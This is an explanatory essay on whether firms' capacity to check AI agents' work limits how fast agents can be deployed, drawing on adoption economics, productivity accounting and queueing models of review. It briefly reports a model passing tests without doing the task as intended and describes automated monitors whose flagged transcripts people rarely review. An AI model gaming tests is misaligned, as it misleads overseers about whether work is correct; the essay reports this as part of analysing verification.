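# Whether organizational verification capacity should set the pace of AI agent deployment

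## What does it mean for verification to set the pace?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with little human direction along the way. Suppose an engineer at a payments company gives one a report that some customers see the wrong currency on their receipts. In about five minutes, the agent finds the function that formats prices, rewrites it, runs the existing tests and proposes the change. The engineer then needs an hour to decide whether the change is safe to merge, however quickly the agent produced it. She has to work out whether the old behaviour was a mistake or something another system relies on, and whether the fix also affects refunds.

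Firms that adopt agents face this imbalance many times a day. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the human capacity to check machine work now limits economic growth more than a shortage of intelligence does. If this is right, firms might do well to deploy agents only as fast as they can check the agents' work, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

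Verification means finding out, by any human or automated method, whether an output or action is correct, safe and what the firm wanted. The engineer's hour and the test run before it both count as verification. An organization's verification capacity is how much work it can check to a stated standard in a given time. Integration means fitting verified output into products, processes and decisions so that it produces value. For the receipt fix, that means releasing a new version of the software and telling the support staff what changed.

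A binding constraint is the only limit whose loosening would raise output now. Say the company's agents propose 40 changes a day, its engineers can check 10, and its release process can handle 15. The company ships at most 10, even if the agents work twice as fast. Hiring enough reviewers to check 20 would raise that to 15, but then the release process becomes the binding constraint and more reviewers add nothing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares firms that budget for AI licences before they budget for checking to a factory that adds machines at the start of the line without adding inspection or shipping, which only moves the queue.

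The stated standard matters as much as the hours, because those engineers could approve all 40 changes by skimming them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) uses G for the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive and H for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. When G is no larger than H, reviewers can engage with each decision. Once G passes H, each decision gets less time, and when G is many times H, approval becomes a formality.

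Reviewer quality also affects what a firm can safely hand to an agent. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which cases an agent handles alone and which go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies met the requirements only by sending every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent. Both rates are assumed, so the result shows how sensitive deployment is to reviewer quality but doesn't measure how good real reviewers are. A firm can measure its own reviewers by slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and counting how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

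### Ways of checking, and what they miss

The engineer who reads the change is inspecting an output, which can reveal that the agent solved the wrong problem but depends on the reader's attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses research on overreliance, in which a person accepts an incorrect AI output. Participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. For a tired reviewer reading a long and plausible change, checking takes more effort and the consequences of an error are less obvious.

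Tests take less effort to repeat. A unit test checks one small piece of a program. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, points out that it can pass while the feature is broken, because the agent's code and the test are based on the same misunderstanding. He prefers end-to-end tests, which use the product as a customer would (sign up, put an item in the cart, pay, see a confirmation), though they run more slowly and fail more often when the product is working. Property tests start from a rule, such as "a balance never becomes negative", and generate thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. All of these tests cover only what somebody thought to specify. A model may also pass a test without doing the task as intended, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

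When agents send emails or alter databases, checking the finished work can come too late. Watching actions as they happen lets a person or a program pause the agent or take away its access. But every step may look permissible even when the result is wrong, and a busy system produces more alerts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's own reporting that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Whether that is enough depends on how well the monitors pick out serious cases, and reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal what the monitors missed.

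The remaining method is to wait for real-world results. A fault that affects only refunds in yen may go unnoticed until a customer in Japan asks for one. Waiting provides evidence that no test can, but the evidence arrives after the harm and can be hard to interpret. If sales fall after an agent changes prices, the cause may be either the new prices or the season.

### Why some work costs more to check

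If verification sets the pace, deployment depends partly on whether people can recognize a correct result. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a range of cases. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Some easy checks also establish less than they seem to. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search as easy to verify because a person can click a link to see whether it is real. The click shows only that the page exists, and someone still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the agent's statement.

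Preparation can reduce the work of verification. A maths answer is trivial to check against an answer key, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading every line. So a firm can build part of its verification capacity in advance, at least where it knows what a right answer would look like. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, which it compares to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. The differences between these tasks matter for budgets because more money will buy more checks of a contract that takes a lawyer two days to read, but it won't settle what counts as a good company strategy.

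Another part is how soon errors show. Catalini and colleagues make this the centre of their model, where the cost of verifying task *i* is

c(i) = w(S) × t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the time until the outcome is known, S is the checker's experience and w(S) is the wage for that level of experience. For a compiler error, t is milliseconds, while for a venture capital investment it is years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if the checker does little during it, because someone remains answerable for the outcome until it is known. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts are expensive. A checker with twice the experience at three times the wage costs one and a half times as much per task. By the same reasoning, Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because people could check them in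 seconds.

The cost of an error enters this model only indirectly, through the most a firm would pay to have a task checked. A task counts as affordable to verify if c(i) falls below that budget. The model leaves out that a dangerous task needs a stricter check as well as a bigger budget. For example, checking a drug dose takes more than the glance that is enough for a typo on a receipt.

It also matters whether the firm can undo the error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave irreversible, high-impact, novel or low-confidence ones to people, with a limit on each reviewer's load at each risk level. But an error can become harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. The payments company can restore its old receipt code within minutes of somebody noticing the fault, but by then the agent's other changes may depend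 on the new code.

### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now complete many well-defined technical tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Performance varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained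 models. Newer models keep improving, and METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Agents are less widely used than AI in general. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, a figure that includes chat assistants, while 40% of those at large organizations and 22% at smaller ones reported scaling agents.

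### Three claims

The descriptive claim is that verification, not model capability, limits the productive use of agents. Some firms describe their situation this way. In the small group of companies that *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers, human evaluation remained "the trusted gate and a deployment bottleneck". One company avoided AI-written code for embedded systems (the software inside devices) because review and debugging remained difficult. Since the firm never gave this work to an agent, no backlog of unchecked work would have formed, so counting backlogs would understate how much verification limits the use of agents.

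Capability is harder to separate from verification than the claim suggests. Suppose that 6 of the 10 changes the payments company can check each day are good enough to ship. A model that writes changes faster would leave the company at 6, while one whose changes pass nine times in ten would get it to 9 with the same reviewers. Checking is a bottleneck because more output of the same quality is useless, but it is not strictly the only binding constraint, since a more reliable model would still help.

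The strongest version of the claim also assumes that agent work adds nothing to productive capacity if nobody can affordably verify it. In the model that Catalini and colleagues build, such work counts as waste and risk, and the conclusion that verification limits output follows almost directly. Real firms get some value from unchecked work that happens to be right, so their limit depends partly on the standard they choose to hold to.

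A further difficulty is that models tend to be weakest at the work that is hardest to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Recent evidence fits this claim. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. If a firm keeps agents away from such work, an outsider can't easily tell whether the firm lacks checkers or the models can't do the work. The clearest evidence would come from changing checking capacity while holding model ability fixed,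 or the reverse.

The prudential claim is that a firm serves its own goals better if it deploys agents no faster than it can check them. This can be false even where checking is the bottleneck. A firm whose agents summarize internal meetings may gain by skipping most checks, because a wrong summary causes only a few minutes of confusion. The same firm would be foolish to let agents pay invoices with so few checks. Whether to wait for checks depends on how much harm the uncaught errors would do, compared with the value of the work that would be delayed.

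The policy claim is that governments should make firms keep to that pace, because other people bear part of the harm from a firm's decisions. Economists call such harm an externality. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarizes Catalini's version, in which firms keep the gains from unverified agents while the risk spreads across society.

The descriptive claim can be true where the policy claim is false. A film studio might use agents to write software scripts that sort its footage. If the two engineers who check the scripts can't keep up, and half the scripts sit unused, verification limits the studio's output. But if the studio keeps backups, a faulty script wastes only the studio's time, and a regulator would have no harm to outsiders to prevent.

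Imagine a debt collector whose agents send 10,000 letters a day that nobody checks. The number of overdue accounts, not the capacity to check letters, limits its output. Suppose 1% of the letters go to people who owe nothing, and each mistake costs the company $2 in complaints and the recipient $200 in time and worry. Checking every letter would cost $1 apiece, or $10,000 a day. If the checks caught every mistake, they would save the company $200 a day and the recipients $20,000. The company therefore does better by not checking, but there is a case for requiring verification even though the descriptive and prudential claims are both false.

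## What does past research on technology adoption predict?

Firms have often taken decades to gain much from a technology that already worked. Economists and management researchers were studying this delay long before AI agents existed, and their theories predict a gap between what agents can do and what firms gain from them. But in most of these theories, the gap comes from missing knowledge or slow reorganization, and checking agents' work is at most part of either. A slow start for agents is therefore weak evidence that verification sets the pace of adoption.

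### Knowledge inside the firm

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that some firms make better use of outside discoveries than others largely because they already know more about related subjects. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that people remember new things by linking them to concepts they already have, so those with more related concepts learn faster. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language. A firm's learning also depends on communication. A specialist who follows a new field achieves little if colleagues lack the background to understand the new ideas. If everyone has the same background, they communicate easily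 but may miss ideas from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal therefore recommend that employees' knowledge overlap only in part.

A firm can't simply buy this capacity. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and specific to the firm, such as its routines and which employees know what, and new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. Verification depends on this kind of knowledge. The engineer at the payments company had to work out whether another system relied on the old receipt format. A contractor who programs just as well would take longer to find out, so the company couldn't double its verification capacity in a month by hiring.

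Absorptive capacity also accumulates. What a firm learns this year makes learning easier next year and helps it judge early signs that a technology will matter. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field overlooks those signs, and by the time it notices them, catching up is harder than keeping up would have been. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout", in which the firm may never absorb new knowledge in that field, however valuable. This can happen even when each year's decision not to invest makes sense given what the firm knows at the time.

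Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this theory on R&D spending in up to 1,719 lines of business. If R&D helps firms learn from outsiders as well as make their own discoveries, firms should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to use. The results largely fit that prediction. The additional R&D was greatest where firms drew on knowledge from universities, followed by government labs, materials suppliers and finally equipment suppliers, whose knowledge is closest to ready for use. By analogy, a firm should need more in-house knowledge to use a general-purpose agent than to use a product that a supplier has already adapted to matching invoices. The test doesn't establish lockout, though, because it compares spending across industries rather than following firms that stopped investing.

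Zahra and George (2002) later divided the concept in two. Potential absorptive capacity covers acquiring and assimilating knowledge, while realized capacity covers transforming and exploiting it. A firm whose staff have all tried agents, but whose products and procedures haven't changed, has high potential capacity but little realized capacity. Todorova and Durisin (2007) objected that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not a later stage. In their view, firms assimilate knowledge that fits their existing ways of thinking and have to change those ways when it doesn't fit. An agent that drafts one change for an engineer to read fits the usual idea of code review, but one that produces 40 overnight may force the company to reconsider what it wants from a review.

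### Forty years of electric motors

A general purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, and its benefits depend on further inventions and reorganization by its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) describe such technologies more as opportunities for further work than as finished solutions. Their central idea is complementary invention, in which progress in the technology makes its users' own research more productive and so multiplies the original gain. For example, cheaper computer chips made it worthwhile for manufacturers to design new products around them.

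The standard example is the electric factory. Paul David used it in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200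 looms. Later factories used several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. Finally, factories put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

Giving each machine its own electric motor, known as unit drive, saved energy, but the larger benefit was that factories could change their layout. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one section without shutting down the rest. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, when many factories made these changes.

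| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% (in 1900) | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a rarity to the main source of factory power. Output per unit of capital fell by 30% over the same period, then rose by half in ten years. During that rise, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The figures for electricity's share of factory power come from *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* and from David and Wright, and the productivity figures come from Devine.

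In David and Wright's account, factory owners delayed electrifying because replacing a serviceable steam-era plant didn't pay, and because electricity from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. They were not waiting to find out whether motors worked. By 1891, according to Devine, engineers had thoroughly compared the costs of turning shafts by steam and by electricity. Electrification therefore supports the general claim that a technology has to wait for its complements, but it gives no particular support to the idea that agents are waiting for verification, or to comparing human review of each output to the old shaft and belts.

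Electricity alone did not produce the 1920s surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer. David and Wright treat this as a largely separate development that coincided with electrification. They also worry that economists apply the term "general purpose technology" too freely, to everything from the waterwheel to lasers and the factory system. The category is too broad to predict whether agents will need a few years or several decades.

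### Why productivity can appear to fall first

Some of the delay may be an artefact of accounting. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) observe in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and reorganization. This spending is an investment because it pays off later, but balance sheets rarely list it as an asset. As a result, measured productivity first dips and later overshoots, roughly in the shape of a J.

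Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, for a total of $10 million. In the first year, ten of them leave their usual work to write test cases, record the unwritten rules that reviewers apply and train colleagues to check agents' output. Sales fall to $9 million. In the accounts, output per employee falls 10%, to $90,000. But if what the ten built is worth $1 million, the firm's true output hasn't changed.

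In the second year the ten return to their usual jobs, and the new tests and rules allow the firm to sell an extra $400,000 of goods a year. The accounts show $104,000 per employee, almost 16% more than the year before. The employees appear to have become much more productive, but the extra output comes from an asset nobody recorded. If the asset lasts three years, it returns $1.2 million on a $1 million investment, a decent result but far less dramatic than the 16% rise makes it look.

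For a whole economy and a single type of capital, such as computers, the error is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Both growth rates on the left are for total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. On the right, z is the price of a computer and λ is its value once installed, including the training and reorganization that go with it. zI/Y is spending on computers as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that spending, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

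Suppose each dollar spent on computers comes with two dollars of hidden investment, so λ/z is 3, and spending on computers equals 2% of output. If that spending grows by 30% a year and the stock of computers grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If spending growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.2 points. The error disappears when the two rates are equal, even if firms continue to make hidden investments.

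In the 2021 version of the article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it included the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of these hidden assets from how much more investors pay for a firm than its recorded assets would explain. If investors were overpaying for technology firms, the estimate is too high. They called the effects of AI itself "small but growing", based on data that end years before today's agents.

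A manager can always excuse a bad year as the bottom of the J-curve, because the first-year accounts look the same even if the test cases in the example turn out to be useless. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, cautions against assuming that gains will follow whenever performance is initially weak. A firm can guard against this by writing down beforehand what it is building and by when it expects gains.

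### Ding, and "AI as Normal Technology"

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies similar reasoning to countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains more from spreading a general purpose technology through many industries than from leading in its invention. In the late 19th century Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based production widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where more industries took up computing. If firms resemble countries in this respect, early access to the best model matters less than how many departments can use a good one. Ding's cases are few and span decades, and they don't show whether the skill in short supply today is checking, redesigning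 work or something else.

The best-known application of this tradition to AI is the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they treat AI as a general purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They separate steps that people tend to merge, which *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, developing a new language model is invention, and building a legal research tool with it is innovation. Adoption comes when lawyers choose to use the tool. In this scheme, diffusion also requires firms to change their procedures and courts to change their rules.

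Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to be slow because organizations and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a slide presentation in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. The essay's emphasis on safety is close to the verification claim, since a hospital that waits for evidence before it trusts a system is waiting for verification. But the essay also lists other causes of delay. Even with perfect evidence, a hospital might still need new contracts, job descriptions and a change in the law.

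The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents can each be right 90% of the time but need different amounts of checking. If one fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, the firm can send those to a person and let the rest through. If the other fails at random, the firm has to check everything or accept the errors.

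People who expect AI to replace workers slowly often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a claim he has since withdrawn. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. This is good evidence against quick replacement, but it doesn't show what slowed it. Demand for scans, legal liability and the limits of the models could all have kept radiologists in work.

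Some of the criticism is more about how much AI will eventually change than how fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that diffusion is slow in safety-critical areas but argues that AI may transform human life more than any earlier technology, so "normal" is misleading. A different objection comes from *AI 2027*, which *Lab vs. Life* describes as a scenario where superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab. A lab that uses its own AI to speed up its research doesn't need hospitals or law firms to reorganize first. Slow adoption by customers would then restrain capability progress less than the essay assumes, although customers would still have to fit the resulting systems into their own work.

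AI's faster adoption also weakens a simple comparison with electricity. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, most respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular AI use, whereas electric motors took more than thirty years to supply half of factory power. But a firm can count as a regular user by giving its marketing staff a chatbot. The survey's much lower figures for scaling agents are a better measure of diffusion in the essay's sense, though even these are high compared with electricity's adoption in 1900.

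### How much of this carries over to agents?

Verification is only part of absorptive capacity. A firm also has to notice which tasks suit an agent, give it access to the right data and change what staff do with the results. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists five factors that can weaken the gains: how the organization arranges the people who set AI policy and those who use AI, how skilled individual workers are, how quickly they learn, how far the organization can change its targets, and whether it rewards fair use. Apart from workers' skill, these are mostly about management. Skill includes the ability to recognize a bad output, and Cho and colleagues note that verification in high-risk uses can reduce the labour savings from AI.

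Cho and colleagues' model also conflicts with the idea of a single binding constraint. It multiplies a score for organizational structure by a score for incentives, each between 0 and 1. A firm with scores of 0.5 and 0.8 uses 40% of its effective AI expertise, and improving either score would raise that figure. In the payments company's pipeline, by contrast, faster agents or faster releases added nothing until reviewing sped up. Cho and colleagues assume their formula and don't estimate it, so it can't show which account is right. Both probably apply in most firms, because work waits for a reviewer while poor training or bad incentives reduce the value of all the waiting work.

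Absorptive capacity is also hard to measure. Researchers often use R&D spending as a proxy, but a law firm may have no R&D budget and still know a great deal about checking documents. In a meta-analysis, Zou, Ertug and George (2018) found a stronger link between absorptive capacity and innovation when studies measured the capacity with surveys than when they used archival proxies. Surveys may capture it better, or managers of innovative firms may rate themselves generously. At worst the concept becomes circular, with a firm's absorptive capacity inferred from whether it succeeded with agents. Verification capacity is easier to measure before deployment, at least for routine work, because a firm can count its reviewers' hours and test how many planted errors they catch.

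AI may also reduce the effort of absorbing it, which no earlier technology in this literature could do to the same degree. An agent can explain unfamiliar code, draft test cases and train a new employee. Cohen and Levinthal expected technologies that need little expertise from their users to spread faster, and gave user-friendly computers as an example. An experiment that Cho and colleagues cite is consistent with this. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices, who had the least prior knowledge.

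In another experiment they cite, however, management consultants who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those who worked without it. Both experiments tested chat assistants that are now several generations old, so the effect sizes are out of date. The contrast still suggests that AI can more easily replace the knowledge needed to produce an answer than the knowledge needed to see that an answer is wrong. If so, verification will make up a growing share of the work of absorption as the other parts get easier. This is probably the best case for treating agents differently from motors, but it is an inference from two experiments.

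Cohen and Levinthal's theory of lockout suggests that a firm that avoids agents until it can check everything may lose more than a few years' output, because its staff won't learn how agents fail. This favours starting early on work the firm can check. It gives little support for deploying agents faster than the firm can check their work, because a firm that never finds out which outputs were wrong doesn't learn much from them. And if each new model fails in new ways, today's experience becomes outdated and latecomers lose less than the theory implies.

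### Telling a verification limit from a general lag

A company that pays for 500 agent licences and uses 100 might have too few reviewers, have reviewers who know the wrong systems, or be waiting for a better model. Choo separates these possibilities (a missing complement, a poor match and a decision to wait) because they produce the same gap between input and output but need different remedies. The J-curve makes the diagnosis harder because building verification capacity is itself a hidden investment, so disappointing first-year figures could reflect either a shortage of checking or a general adjustment lag.

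A randomized trial could test whether companies are limited by verification or by staff not yet knowing which tasks to delegate to agents. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its teams an additional reviewer and better automated tests, and leave the model, targets and release process unchanged. If verification is the limit, those teams should deliver more correct work within weeks. If delegation is the limit, the new reviewers will have little to do. The company would need to use reviewers who already know its systems, since newcomers might fail to help just because they don't know them yet.

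Where nobody can run such a trial, researchers can look at where work waits. If verification is the limit, finished work piles up before review, whereas a general adjustment lag leaves approved work waiting to be integrated. Queues don't include tasks that a firm never gives to an agent, so researchers also need to look at which tasks it delegates. Reconciling three departments' accounts every night is easy to check because the totals either match or they don't, but it may require all three departments to change their procedures. A one-off legal memo requires no new procedures but takes a lawyer hours to check. We would therefore expect firms with a general adjustment lag to be slow to delegate the reconciliation, and firms limited by verification to be slow to delegate the memo. A manager who names "lack of trust" as the main barrier in a survey could mean either problem, so that answer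 doesn't distinguish between them.

A general lag should shrink as staff gain experience with the same model, even if the firm adds no checking. It should also be much weaker in new firms, just as unit drive was easier to install in a new factory than in one full of shafts and belts. A company that started this year and built all its procedures around agents has little to reorganize, so if its output still stops rising where people have to approve the work, old habits can't be the main reason.

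## When does checking cancel the time that AI saves?

AI saves human time on a task only if checking the draft and repairing whatever slips through takes less time than doing the task by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write this condition as

r + p(r) × μ_R < τ_H

Here r is the time a person spends reviewing the draft, p(r) is the chance that an error gets past that review, and τ_H is the average time the task takes by hand. μ_R is the average rework, meaning later human work, that an escaped error causes. Drafting speed doesn't appear because Bartolucci and Vivo assume that drafting takes no human time.

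Bartolucci and Vivo's main example uses illustrative numbers, not measurements. A task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person reviews each draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts need rework later. The average comes to 0.85 hours per task, which implies that each rework takes about 2 hours 20 minutes. AI therefore saves an average of nine minutes per task. The saving would disappear if just over 21% of drafts needed rework, or if the average rework took 3 hours 20 minutes.

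In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts reported taking 404 minutes on average to do a task, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version. If the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch, AI saves time only when more than 27% of drafts (109/404) are good enough. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have been slower than working by hand. They preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. GPT-5 drafted 90 times as fast as the experts worked, but review and rework reduced the overall speedup to 1.12 times.

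Better models have changed this calculation considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the later model won or tied 84.9% of the time. If a tie counts as good enough and review still takes 109 minutes, the expected human time falls to about 170 minutes, which is 2.4 times as fast as working by hand. Review makes up almost two-thirds of that time, compared with less than a third for GPT-5. Even a perfect model could not make the work more than 3.7 times as fast (404/109) unless review got faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this kind of limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to agents. If people must still do a quarter of the work, no number of agents can make the job more than four times as fast.

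These estimates are rough. Assuming that every losing draft must be redone is harsh, since the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing drafts was "acceptable but subpar". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore gives a range for GPT-5, from 1.12 times as fast if every losing draft needs a full redo to 3.56 times if none needs repair. But the calculation also assumes that review catches every error, which favors AI, and graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

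### Why waits can grow while tasks get shorter

A task also has to wait for someone to start on it. Bartolucci and Vivo treat an organization as a single queue in front of a team, with tasks arriving at random. The wait depends on how close the team is to capacity and on how much the tasks vary in length.

Suppose nine tasks take half an hour each and a tenth takes four hours because somebody had to repair an error that got through. The average is 0.85 hours, less than if all ten had taken an hour. But everything that arrives during the four-hour task has to wait for it to finish. A new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one, and then has longer to wait, so the wait depends on the average of the squared task times. That average is 1.83 for these ten tasks and 1 for ten one-hour tasks.

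Let λ be the number of tasks arriving per hour, m the average human time per task and q the average of that time squared. Take a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour. A new task first waits for the team to finish what it is doing, which takes λq/2 hours on average. It then waits for the tasks ahead of it in the queue. If the average wait is W, there are λW of those on average, each taking m hours. So W = λq/2 + λmW, and solving for W with a general capacity of C hours of attention per hour gives

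W = λq / [2C(C − λm)]

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the 1930s. As λm approaches C, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

In the example, C is 1. Bartolucci and Vivo describe variability by the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. This coefficient is 0.10 by hand, so q is 1² × 1.10 = 1.10. With AI the coefficient is 1.25, so q is 0.85² × 2.25, or about 1.63. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait is 0.5 × 1.10 / [2 × (1 − 0.5)] = 0.55 hours by hand and 0.5 × 1.63 / [2 × (1 − 0.425)] = 0.71 hours with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is longer by hand, at 4.95 hours compared with 3.11 with AI.

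| Tasks per hour | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI (hours) | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.76 | grows without limit | 14.61 |

The two waits are equal at λ = C(q_H − q_A)/(q_H τ_A − q_A τ_H), where H stands for the manual route and A for the AI route. With these numbers, that rate is 0.76 tasks an hour. Below it, the team has time to spare, so the shorter average task reduces the wait by less than the occasional long repair adds. Above it, the team is closer to overload, and the time saved on the average task matters more.

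Bartolucci and Vivo call the longer wait the "variance wedge", but in their example it does little harm. Counting both the wait and the work, AI makes a task take longer only when between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks arrive per hour, and then by little more than a minute. The effect would be larger if errors were rarer but took longer to fix. If the squared coefficient of variation with AI were 4 and the average stayed at 0.85 hours, the wait at 0.5 tasks per hour would be 1.57 hours, almost three times the wait without AI.

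The limit on volume matters more to a firm that wants to run many agents. The team can sustain just under one task an hour by hand and 1/0.85, or about 1.18, with AI, even though drafting is instantaneous. To go much further, the firm has to shorten review or reduce the share of drafts that need rework. If that share fell from 15% to 5% and review still took half an hour, the limit would rise to 1.62 tasks an hour. A more reliable model or better tests could achieve that.

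### Why busy reviewers check less

Real reviewers don't give every draft the same half hour. A vague citation or a missing calculation makes them look harder. In a second version of the model, the reviewer uses such signs to estimate π, the chance that a draft contains an error. After r hours of review, the chance that an error remains is πe^(−κr), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. An escaped error costs K. An hour of reviewing costs θ, because it delays everything else in the queue. The reviewer picks r to make the total cost as small as possible:

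θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start, reviewing lowers the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour. It is worth starting only if that exceeds θ, so the reviewer skips any draft whose risk is below

π* = θ/(κK)

Riskier drafts get ln(π/π*)/κ hours, just enough to reduce the remaining risk to π*. When θ is higher, the reviewer therefore skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest. This is rational because checking has become more expensive, even though the drafts are no safer.

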